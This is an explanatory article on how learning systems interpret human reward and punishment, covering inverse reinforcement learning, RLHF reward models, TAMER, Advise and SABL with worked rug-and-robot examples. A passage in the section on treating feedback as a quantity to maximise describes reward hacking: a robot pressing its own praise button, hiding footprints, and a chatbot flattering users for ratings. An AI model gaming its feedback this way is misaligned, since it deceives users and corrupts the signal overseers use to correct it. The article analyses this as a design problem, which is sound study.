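# Reward and punishment as evidence of what people want: how learning systems interpret human feedback

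## Learning a person's goals from what they do

People often train an animal or a machine by reacting to its behaviour. They give a dog a treat when it sits, or press the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Researchers call such a reaction *evaluative feedback*. It is a positive or negative response to a behaviour, without a demonstration of what to do instead. The *trainer* is the person who gives the feedback, and the *learner* is the machine (in some experiments a virtual animal) that adapts to it.

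A learner can simply repeat whatever earned praise, or it can treat feedback as evidence about the trainer's goal and pursue that goal in situations where the trainer never commented. Researchers who take the second approach assume that the trainer's reactions reflect an *intended reward*, a hidden function that scores each piece of behaviour as the trainer would want. How the learner should infer this function depends on what people mean when they praise or scold, and researchers have built quite different assumptions about that into their systems.

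Most of the tools come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

### States, policies, rewards and values

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates how goals can be inferred with the example of a robot that has to cross a grid of squares with a rug in it. In a small room of this kind, the robot might be two squares from the door, with the rug covering the square in between. It can cross the rug in two moves or go around it on bare boards in four.

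A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future. In this room the robot's square is enough. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one square forward or sideways. A *policy* is a rule for acting in each state, and the *target policy* is the one the trainer wants the learner to follow. Since a policy may involve chance, the usual notation gives a probability:

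π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s

A complete run of states and actions, from the rug's edge to the door, is a *trajectory*.

The *reward function* attaches a number to every move:

R(s, a, s′) = the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′

The robot's owner might score its moves +10 for reaching the door, −4 for stepping on the rug, and 0 for anything else. These numbers describe what she wants done and leave the method to the robot. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, says rewards should always be used this way. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The chapter also states the assumption behind the whole approach, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts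 to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites the pair's earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them step by step, and the sum is the *return*:

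G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the route over the rug has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The detour reaches the door on the fourth move and has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the owner is better off if the robot takes the detour. If she did not mind about the rug, the route over it would have a return of 9 and the robot should take it.

Two further quantities look ahead from a given point. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from there under a policy:

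V(s) = the average of G when the robot starts in s and follows π

The *action value* is the return to expect if the robot first takes one particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

If the robot finishes whichever route it starts, Q at the edge of the rug is 5 for stepping forward and 7.29 for stepping aside. If it chooses between those steps with equal probability, V there is the average of the two Q values, about 6.1.

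### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner observes somebody who knows the task and looks for a reward function that would explain what they do. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One attraction is that people can often do things whose reward they could not write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where a person trades off many considerations at once and would struggle to put a number on each. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. For the robot, Jeon and colleagues use three such weights, for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal.

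Now let the owner walk the room herself. She goes round the rug. What has the robot learned about her reward function?

Her detour reveals less about her goals than one might hope. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the elementary difficulties. A reward function that gives every move the same number makes all behaviour equally good, including her detour. Doubling every reward doesn't change what she should do. Quite different reward functions can also make the same route best. In this room, the detour is best for any rug penalty above 1.71, so she would take the same path whether the owner finds footprints mildly annoying or the rug is a priceless heirloom.

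There is a stranger kind of ambiguity, which goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Give every square a number Φ, its potential. Then alter the reward of each move by adding the discounted potential of the square it reaches and subtracting the potential of the square it leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the rug has a potential of 5 and every other square has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the rug now earns −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and stepping from the rug to the door earns 10 − 5 = 5. The route over the rug still has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and the detour still has a return of 7.29. The best behaviour is therefore the same as before, even though anyone who read the new rewards one by one would conclude that the owner enjoys seeing the robot on her rug. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever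 the environment.

Skalse and Abate find that ambiguity about the person's reward function does no harm if the person behaves as the learner's model assumes and the learner uses the inferred reward in the same environment with the same discount rate. Every reward function that fits the evidence then leads to the same best behaviour. (The function that is zero everywhere is ruled out if the learner assumes that people take all equally good actions some of the time.) But this guarantee fails if the environment or the discount rate changes even slightly. Two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 in the new setting, on a scale from 0 to 1.

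Suppose that a sideways step in the owner's room never ends in a slide onto the rug. Her behavior there doesn't depend on the number that the reward function gives such a slide, so any number fits what she does, even an enormous one. If the robot then moves to a room with polished boards, where one sideways step in fifty ends in a slide, that arbitrary number can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

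More varied evidence makes it easier to identify a person's reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if a person acts with a certain amount of randomness, demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. This result also requires the person to be good at the task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead considered a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, the observer can work out which action is best, but no method can guarantee to recover the sizes of the rewards.

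### Allowing for mistakes

Real people sometimes walk over the rug by accident. A learner that took every step as optimal would have to conclude that the owner had no objection to it. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, in which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible. If a person picks from a set of options, the probability of option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

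where r(c) is the reward of the option, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the set. For a demonstration, the set contains all the trajectories the person could have performed. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can look identical.

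The rule has more than one justification. A person will follow it exactly if they add random noise from a particular distribution to each option's reward and then choose the option with the highest total. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it as the most random pattern of choice available to someone who accepts results within a fixed margin of the best. Neither derivation shows that people actually choose this way, and Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data that researchers generate with standard models of this sort.

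With the rule in hand, the learner can update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning, so the learner assigns probabilities to different reward functions instead of choosing one.

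In an example with just two candidates and β = 1, the owner either minds about the rug (penalty 4) or does not (penalty 0). The robot assigns each a 50 per cent probability at the start. It shows her the two routes and asks which she prefers, and she picks the detour.

| | Route over the rug | Detour | Probability that she picks the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She minds | 5 | 7.29 | 0.91 |
| She does not mind | 9 | 7.29 | 0.15 |

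The updated probability that she minds is 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.15), or about 86 per cent. If she independently makes the same choice again, it rises to 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on β. After one choice, the probability would be 72 per cent if the robot modelled her as careless, with β = 0.5, and 99 per cent with β = 3.

Under this rule, an observer can also learn from a person's mistakes. A perfect planner takes the detour whether the rug penalty is 2 or 4. Somebody who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 crosses the rug 43 per cent of the time if the penalty is 2 and 9 per cent if it is 4, so an observer who watches long enough can tell which penalty applies. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that Boltzmann behaviour reveals how the person's reward function ranks all policies in that environment, while perfect behaviour usually reveals only which policies rank first.

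Comparisons like the owner's choice between two routes are also a standard way to train language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model that has learned to predict text first learns to imitate answers written by experts. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one example, the prompt asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, and a polite apology is preferred to advice to say that you were busy. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the Boltzmann rule with two options makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, comparisons don't determine a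 zero point for the scores, because the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, so the scores show how answers compare with each other but not whether any of them is good or bad.

### When the person only comments

In all of these cases, the person did something that a reward function can score. The owner walked a route or pointed to one of two routes. In evaluative feedback, the trainer instead comments on what somebody else has done.

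Such comments are still useful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The owner may be unable to steer the robot's motors but still know at a glance whether she likes where it went.

A person watches a robot step onto a rug, stop, and step off sideways onto the floorboards. She says "good". She has not demonstrated a route herself, and a reward function that scores trajectories doesn't assign a number to a word. Applying Bayes' theorem requires the probability that she would say "good" if she minded about the rug and the probability that she would say it if she didn't. These probabilities have to come from a theory of why people praise. She may like where the robot is standing now, or she may be relieved because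 yesterday it walked straight across the rug.

A demonstration raises a milder form of the same problem, because the learner must assume that the person is trying to do the task well. The learner has no equally obvious default assumption for interpreting praise. In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed systems that treated human feedback as scores, as information about actions, as estimates of long-run value, as advantages (how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour in that situation) and as preferences between trajectories.

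Researchers have interpreted the owner's "good" in four ways. It may be an amount of reward, which the robot should try to maximize over time. It may mean that stepping off the rug was the correct action on that square. It may mean that the step was better than what the robot had been doing until then. Or the owner, by praising the robot instead of scolding it, may be choosing what it did over what she had expected it to do.

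## The first view: feedback as a quantity to maximise

If the owner's "good" is an amount of reward, the robot doesn't need to model why she said it. An engineer turns her reactions into numbers, say +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and uses them in place of a programmed reward function. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then look for the policy with the highest return, which is now the sum of her future feedback.

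This literal reading has two advantages. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, it doesn't require the engineer to guess how reliable the trainer is. It also lets the engineer use decades of work on reinforcement learning, including methods that pass credit from a late reward back to the early actions that made it possible. With these methods, the owner could in principle praise the robot only when it reaches the door, and the algorithm would learn the steps that lead there.

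The literal reading also fits how psychologists have long explained animal training. According to the theory of operant conditioning, animals repeat behaviour that has led to rewards and drop behaviour that has led to punishment, without needing to know what the trainer had in mind. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, take the word "shaping" from this tradition, where B. F. Skinner used it to mean rewarding successively closer approximations to a target behaviour. A dog learning to roll over might at first get a treat for lying down, and later only for turning onto its side.

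### Learning from literal praise

In May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs let the users of LambdaMOO, an online chat community, reward and punish a program called Cobot. LambdaMOO was a mansion described in text, in which each room was a chat channel. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic, introduce two people to each other, comment on the mood in the room, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which users chime in to agree with a phrase. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. Cobot credited each signal to its latest action, and its learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*). It kept separate estimates for each user, partly so that a few keen trainers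 wouldn't decide how it treated everybody else.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users lost interest quickly, with 218 giving 20 signals or fewer, and for most users Cobot learned hardly any preferences. It learned the preferences of dedicated users much better. One user, who gave 594 signals, liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them 99 per cent of the time. When this user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls.

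Yet Cobot's average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean the learning had gone wrong. Isbell and colleagues think it fell partly because users got bored and partly because satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The roll-call enthusiast gave less and less feedback even as Cobot learned to do what that user liked. This is a problem for the literal reading, which counts silence as zero and therefore as worse than praise. The algorithm cannot distinguish a satisfied user's silence from indifference.

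Trainers can also praise something that hasn't happened yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks and treated every reward as a response to the state of the kitchen and what Sophie had just done.

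Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. An object on the shelf is not progress in the task, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that people were trying to guide the robot towards its next action. A reward meant as "pick up the bowl" instead strengthened whatever Sophie had just done. On average, 69.8 per cent of participants' rewards were positive, and most participants gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was getting things right. All but one participant still taught her the task, so a system that reads feedback literally can learn despite a fair amount of misdirected praise, at least in a small virtual kitchen.

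This approach works less well when feedback is inconsistent. Standard algorithms assume that the reward function stays the same during learning. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system by Pilarski and colleagues that scored praise as +0.5, criticism as −0.5 and silence as 0. The system learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones as the feedback became less consistent. Skinner's kind of shaping is inconsistent by design, since the trainer stops rewarding the dog for merely lying down.

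Someone also has to decide which signal the machine should maximise. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, placed a small talking robot beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and concisely or in detail, which made six styles. After each encounter it received a 1 or a 0 and updated its estimate of how often that style succeeded. The team tried three definitions of success, with about 480 encounters for each:

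| What counted as success | Who judged it | Styles that did best |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of at least 6 out of 7 | The visitor | Normal speed, concise or detailed |
| A goodbye or a thank-you at the end | Three of the researchers, watching remotely | Normal speed, concise |
| At least two turns of conversation | The same researchers | Slow and concise, or fast and detailed |

Fast, detailed speech kept people talking in about 60 per cent of encounters. When the robot was aiming for a proper goodbye, it tried the same style eight times and failed every time. Eight attempts is few, and the team ran the conditions on different floors and at different times, so the visitors may have differed too. Still, it would be surprising if one style were best both at prolonging conversations and at ending them.

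Even the visitors' own ratings needed some interpretation. Song and colleagues counted a 5 out of 7 as a failure, because people in their earlier field studies had rated robots generously and a lower threshold would have counted most encounters as successes.

### The learner that never arrives

The mall robot's choice of style affected only the current encounter. Generous praise creates a worse problem when a learner's actions also determine what it can do next.

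Suppose that two path tiles lead to the owner's door. The robot starts on the first tile and can move one tile forward or one tile back. The owner says "good" (+1) whenever it moves forward and a milder "no" (−0.5) whenever it moves back, and the run ends at the door. A person would take the hint. With a discount rate of 0.9, walking straight to the door has a return of

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

But the robot can also step forward, step back and start again. That has a return of

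1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

So a robot that maximises praise never reaches the door. From the second tile, the last step would earn it 1 and end the run. Stepping back loses 0.5 but lets it earn more praise, and is worth about 2.1 in total.

This is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call it the "positive circuits problem" and point out that it is likely wherever a learner can retrace its steps and its trainer is generous. Later experiments confirmed that people's feedback often contains such cycles. In this example, the robot would finish if the owner gave more than about 2.1 for the last step, but without discounting, the loop's return would be infinite and no finite reward for finishing could exceed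 it.

Engineers make the same mistake. In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). According to Klassen's 2016 lecture on reward design, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the researchers first rewarded the cyclist for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

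The owner can fix her problem by punishing more severely:

| Feedback for a backward step | Return from walking to the door | Return from going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| −0.71 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| −1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

If a backward step earns −1, the robot walks to the door. The break-even point of −0.71 follows from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move without changing which policies are best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping has this property and that additions of any other form can change the best policies in some environments. They traced several well-known failures of reward design to such additions.

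The additions are safe because they cancel out along any route. Over the first two moves from a state s₀, they come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the potential of the state in the middle has disappeared. If the door has a potential of 0, the total for a whole run is −Φ(s₀), whether the robot goes straight there or wanders about for ever. It can't gain anything from a loop.

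In the owner's case, if the first tile has a potential of −1.9, the second −1 and the door 0, each forward step earns exactly +1 and a backward step earns 0.9 × (−1.9) + 1 = −0.71. If she gives −0.5 for a backward step instead, her feedback is equivalent to potential shaping plus an unintended bonus of 0.21 for every backward step. If she gives −1, it is equivalent to the same shaping plus a penalty of 0.29 for every backward step, and the best policy is never to retreat.

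This also shows that the theorem has limited use for a trainer whose feedback is the only reward, because potential shaping preserves a goal that some other reward has already specified. At exactly −0.71, the owner's feedback is only potential shaping, so every policy is equally good and the feedback doesn't favour the door over the path.

### TAMER and the advantages of short sight

Another solution is to leave the feedback as it is and make the robot give less weight to future feedback. With +1 for a forward step and −0.5 for a backward one, the loop is worth more than going to the door only if the discount rate is above about 0.82. Designers seem to have chosen lower rates without explaining why. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems that learned from human feedback discounted the future more steeply than is usual with programmed rewards, where the discount rate is rarely below 0.9.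 Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone presented in 2009, takes this to its limit by setting the discount rate to zero. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback and always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

TAMER starts with a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. When feedback arrives, TAMER compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It makes no adjustment when the trainer is silent, since she may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied.

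If the robot acts quickly, TAMER also has to work out which action the feedback was about. People need time to react, so by the time the owner presses a button the robot may be several moves further on. Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution over the delay. In one of their tasks, the learner acted about every 150 milliseconds and they assumed that each delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the owner presses the button just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The step before it gets 25 per cent and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. The error is then

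error = h − (0.25 Ĥ₂ + 0.375 Ĥ₃ + 0.375 Ĥ₄)

where h is the feedback and Ĥ₂, Ĥ₃ and Ĥ₄ are the predictions for those three steps, counting back from the latest. TAMER corrects the model in the same proportions.

Finally, TAMER takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state. It doesn't need to experiment at random, because if it does something the trainer dislikes, she punishes it until the prediction for that action drops below the prediction for another, which it then tries.

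TAMER learned quickly. Nine people, at least a quarter of whom did not know how to program, trained it to play the computer game Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. Another learning program that Knox and Stone cite needed 120 games to reach 50. The best programs at the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, while most of TAMER's trainers stopped training it by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve it further.

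On the second tile of the owner's path, TAMER predicts +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it goes forward and reaches the door. Its choice doesn't depend on the praise it could collect by staying on the path. Knox and Stone leave thinking ahead to the trainer. An attentive person considers where an action will lead before she approves of it, so her immediate reaction already takes the future into account. For this reason Zhang and colleagues group TAMER with systems that treat feedback as something like an action value, a forecast of how well things will go from here, rather than with those that treat it as reward.

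In their later paper, Knox and Stone tested what happens when a learner looks further ahead. They took feedback from 19 people who had used TAMER to teach a simulated car to climb out of a valley, fitted a model to each person's feedback, and had a new learner maximise the predicted feedback at various discount rates. All 19 learners got the worst possible score at a discount rate of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per run at a discount rate of 1 than at 0, and those the researchers examined were looping through the same states.

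These people had been training a short-sighted learner, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone also had people train learners with five different discount rates in a small maze. Each group had only seven to ten usable participants, but success again fell as the discount rate rose. The trainers did try to adapt. At discount rates of 0.99 and above, most punished more than they praised, and one participant whose learner had a rate of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked.

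TAMER's model records which actions the trainer likes in which situations. Knox and Stone note that this can capture a policy but not the purpose behind it. Suppose the owner has taught her robot to go round the rug, and then somebody leaves a chair on the bare boards. A robot that had learned her goal, to reach the door without crossing the rug, could plan another route. TAMER can only predict her reaction to each step. If she has never seen the robot deal with a chair, those predictions may be poor, and she then has to coach it through the new situation. If she gives no feedback until the robot reaches the door, TAMER also learns nothing about the earlier steps.

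The trainer's skill does not always limit the system's. Zhang and colleagues report that a later version of TAMER, which learned from the images on the screen, played better than the people who trained it.

### Praise and what it reports

A programmed reward function is supposed to define the goal, whereas the owner uses praise to report on progress towards it. She wants the robot at the door, and "good" means that things are going well. Knox and Stone make a related distinction between the *learning objective*, which the algorithm maximises, and the *task objective*, which the trainer uses to judge the result. A learner that does perfectly on the learning objective can still fail on the task objective.

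In these experiments, the total praise a machine collected did not show how well it was doing. The far-sighted car drivers collected more praise but did worse at the task, and Cobot collected less praise while it was learning to please its keenest users.

There is also an objection in principle, which applies even without generous trainers or loops in the path. If praise is the goal, any way of getting it is as good as earning it. Suppose the robot discovers how to press the owner's "good" button. Pressing it once per step gives a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, more than five times what the robot gets for walking to the door. If the owner praises a rug that looks clean, the robot could also get praise by hiding its footprints. Similarly, a chatbot that maximises user ratings might do well by flattering people. None of this requires a fault in the algorithm, and a more capable learner would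 find more of these opportunities.

By contrast, a robot that treats praise as evidence has nothing to gain from pressing the button itself. It will hear "good" whether or not the owner minds about the rug, so the signal is equally probable under both candidate reward functions and, by Bayes' theorem, the robot's beliefs don't change. This depends on the robot's model accounting for who pressed the button. If the model attributes every "good" to the owner's judgement, the robot will mistake its own presses for evidence of what the owner wants.

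A defender of the literal reading can reply that these are design problems, which engineers know how to solve. The cyclist rode in circles because of a reward its designers had written themselves, and nobody concluded from this that programmed rewards were hopeless. Potential shaping has also proved useful outside toy examples. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found that it hardly sped up learning, but was much less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the size of the extra rewards.

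Sometimes the designer can solve the problem without changing the feedback. Knox and Stone changed their maze so that a learner that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept collecting rewards, instead of ending the run. On the owner's path, this would make repeatedly walking to the door worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, compared with 2.9 for going back and forth. In the maze, learners with a discount rate of 0.99 then generally succeeded, and further tests suggested that having the learner look ahead helped people convey where the goal was as well as which steps to take. However, generous praise caused problems again when the learner mainly updated its estimates for squares near its current position, as many algorithms for larger problems do.

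The reply is convincing when an engineer writes the reward function and can check it for loops before the robot moves, but the owner reacts to one step at a time. With a far-sighted learner, she would have to make sure that her praise and punishment never add up to a positive total on any loop the robot might find, and Knox and Stone suspect that this would feel very unnatural to a trainer. The button is a separate problem, because once the robot can produce the signal itself, her decisions about how much praise each step deserves no longer determine its reward.

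## The second view: feedback as a verdict on whether an action was correct

When the owner says "good" as her robot steps forward, she may simply mean that forward was the right way to go. On this view, repeating the praise only makes the robot more confident that forward is correct on that tile. The praise doesn't add up as reward, so the robot gains nothing by looping on the path and walks straight to the door.

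Psychologists have a similar model of how people teach, called action signalling. In machine learning, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes TAMER, which uses predicted feedback in place of a reward, from methods that use feedback as guidance about the policy.

Treating feedback as a verdict makes the trainer's job easier. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) that if the learner adds up its feedback, the trainer has to keep track of the total, so that the penalty for a bad move is larger than the rewards the learner can collect by limiting the damage. If the learner treats feedback as a verdict, she only has to judge the latest action. The engineer also doesn't have to choose arbitrary numbers. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), use the example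 of deciding whether "good" should be worth +3 or +17 when "ok" is worth +1. They add that if silence scores 0, the learner can't tell from that score whether to keep its action or try another.

### Counting the labels

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), turned the verdict reading into an algorithm called Advise. The trainer labels some of the learner's actions "right" or "wrong", and for each action in each state Advise keeps a single number:

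Δ = number of "right" labels − number of "wrong" labels

It also needs an estimate of the trainer's *consistency*, C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. A trainer with C = 1 never mislabels an action, and one with C = 0.5 might as well toss a coin. If an action is as likely as not to be optimal before any labels arrive, Bayes' theorem gives

P(the action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

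With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is correct is 80 per cent after one "right" label, 94 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. A "right" label and a "wrong" label cancel out.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that the trainer has only one optimal action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. The weight of action a becomes

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

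This can mislead the learner if the trainer is easy to please. Suppose the owner doesn't mind which side of the rug the robot passes on, and has so far praised it three times for going left and once for going right. With C = 0.8, the learner gives left 16 times the weight of right.

Advise combines the labels with a programmed reward, such as the score in a game. The learner estimates the probability that each action is best from the labels, and again from its own experience with the reward. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results, so the source with the more certain estimates in a state has more influence there.

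Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated trainer, which let them vary how often it commented and how often it was right. They compared Advise with three methods that first convert labels into rewards. On a scale where 0 is learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the trainer labelled every action correctly. The best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16.

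The experiments also included labels for only a tenth of the actions, labels that were right only 55 per cent of the time, and a moderate case with labels for half the actions and 80 per cent accuracy. Advise always performed near or above the level of learning without feedback, while each of the other methods fell below it at least once. But in the moderate case, one of the other methods beat Advise in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 to its 0.13.

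The method that added labels to the game's reward had the same problem as the owner's robot on the path. In Frogger, it could get stuck in endless loops unless the researchers made the reward for a label very small. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

Advise has only one setting that concerns the trainer, the estimate of C, and a poor estimate can hurt learning. When the true consistency was 0.8, a learner with C set to 0.55 gained little from the labels. A learner with C set to 1 learned faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

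In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), the learner estimates C for each trainer during learning. In a test with eight simulated trainers whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates settled on the true values. A trainer with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the learner can reverse the labels of a trainer it estimates to be usually wrong. Making that estimate requires evidence besides the labels, which here came from the game's score. If the owner's robot had only two possible actions and no evidence except her labels, it couldn't distinguish an owner who is always right from one who wants the opposite and is always wrong.

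A later extension reduces the number of labels the trainer has to give. In Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the trainer labels only the actions the learner is most uncertain about. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, this method kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 89 per cent of the time during training, compared with 80 per cent when the labelled actions were chosen at random and 61 per cent with no feedback. The trainers were also simulated.

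Cederborg and colleagues tried Advise with people. They asked 26 volunteers to watch recorded games of Pac-Man and mark moves as correct or bad, and had a simulated teacher label the same moves. A learner then played 1,000 games with the help of each set of labels:

| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
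| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do better than the volunteers. But it followed only one winning strategy and marked other moves as wrong even when they would also have won. The researchers think the volunteers did better because they accepted several good strategies. The learner in this study used the first of the two formulas, which scores each action separately, so praise for one winning move didn't count against another. If the researchers are right, these volunteers took "correct" to mean something like "a good way to play" rather than "the single best move".

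### When the trainer says nothing

The volunteers also stayed silent about 30 per cent of the time. Advise learns nothing from silence, but a dog whose trainer always gives a treat for a correct response can learn from a missing treat that its response was wrong. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) calls a trainer's habits of giving or withholding feedback a *training strategy*. A trainer with a balanced strategy usually praises correct actions and scolds incorrect ones. A reward-focused trainer praises correct actions and ignores incorrect ones, while a punishment-focused trainer scolds incorrect actions and ignores correct ones. An inactive trainer rarely responds.

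The team had introduced an algorithm that uses these strategies a year earlier. It appears in Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues' *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* under the name SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. Its model of the trainer has two steps. She first judges whether the action agrees with her target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. Then she decides whether to respond. If she thinks the action was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise scolds. This gives a probability for each response:

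| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Scolding | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Silence has two terms because she may stay silent after either judgement.

Suppose the robot's owner is reward-focused. She misjudges one step in twenty (ε = 0.05), and stays silent after 10 per cent of the steps she thinks are correct (μ+ = 0.1) and 90 per cent of those she thinks are incorrect (μ− = 0.9). The robot has two possible actions on a square, exactly one of which is correct, and starts with no information about which one it is.

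| Response | Probability if correct | Probability if incorrect | Updated probability that the action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| Scolding | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

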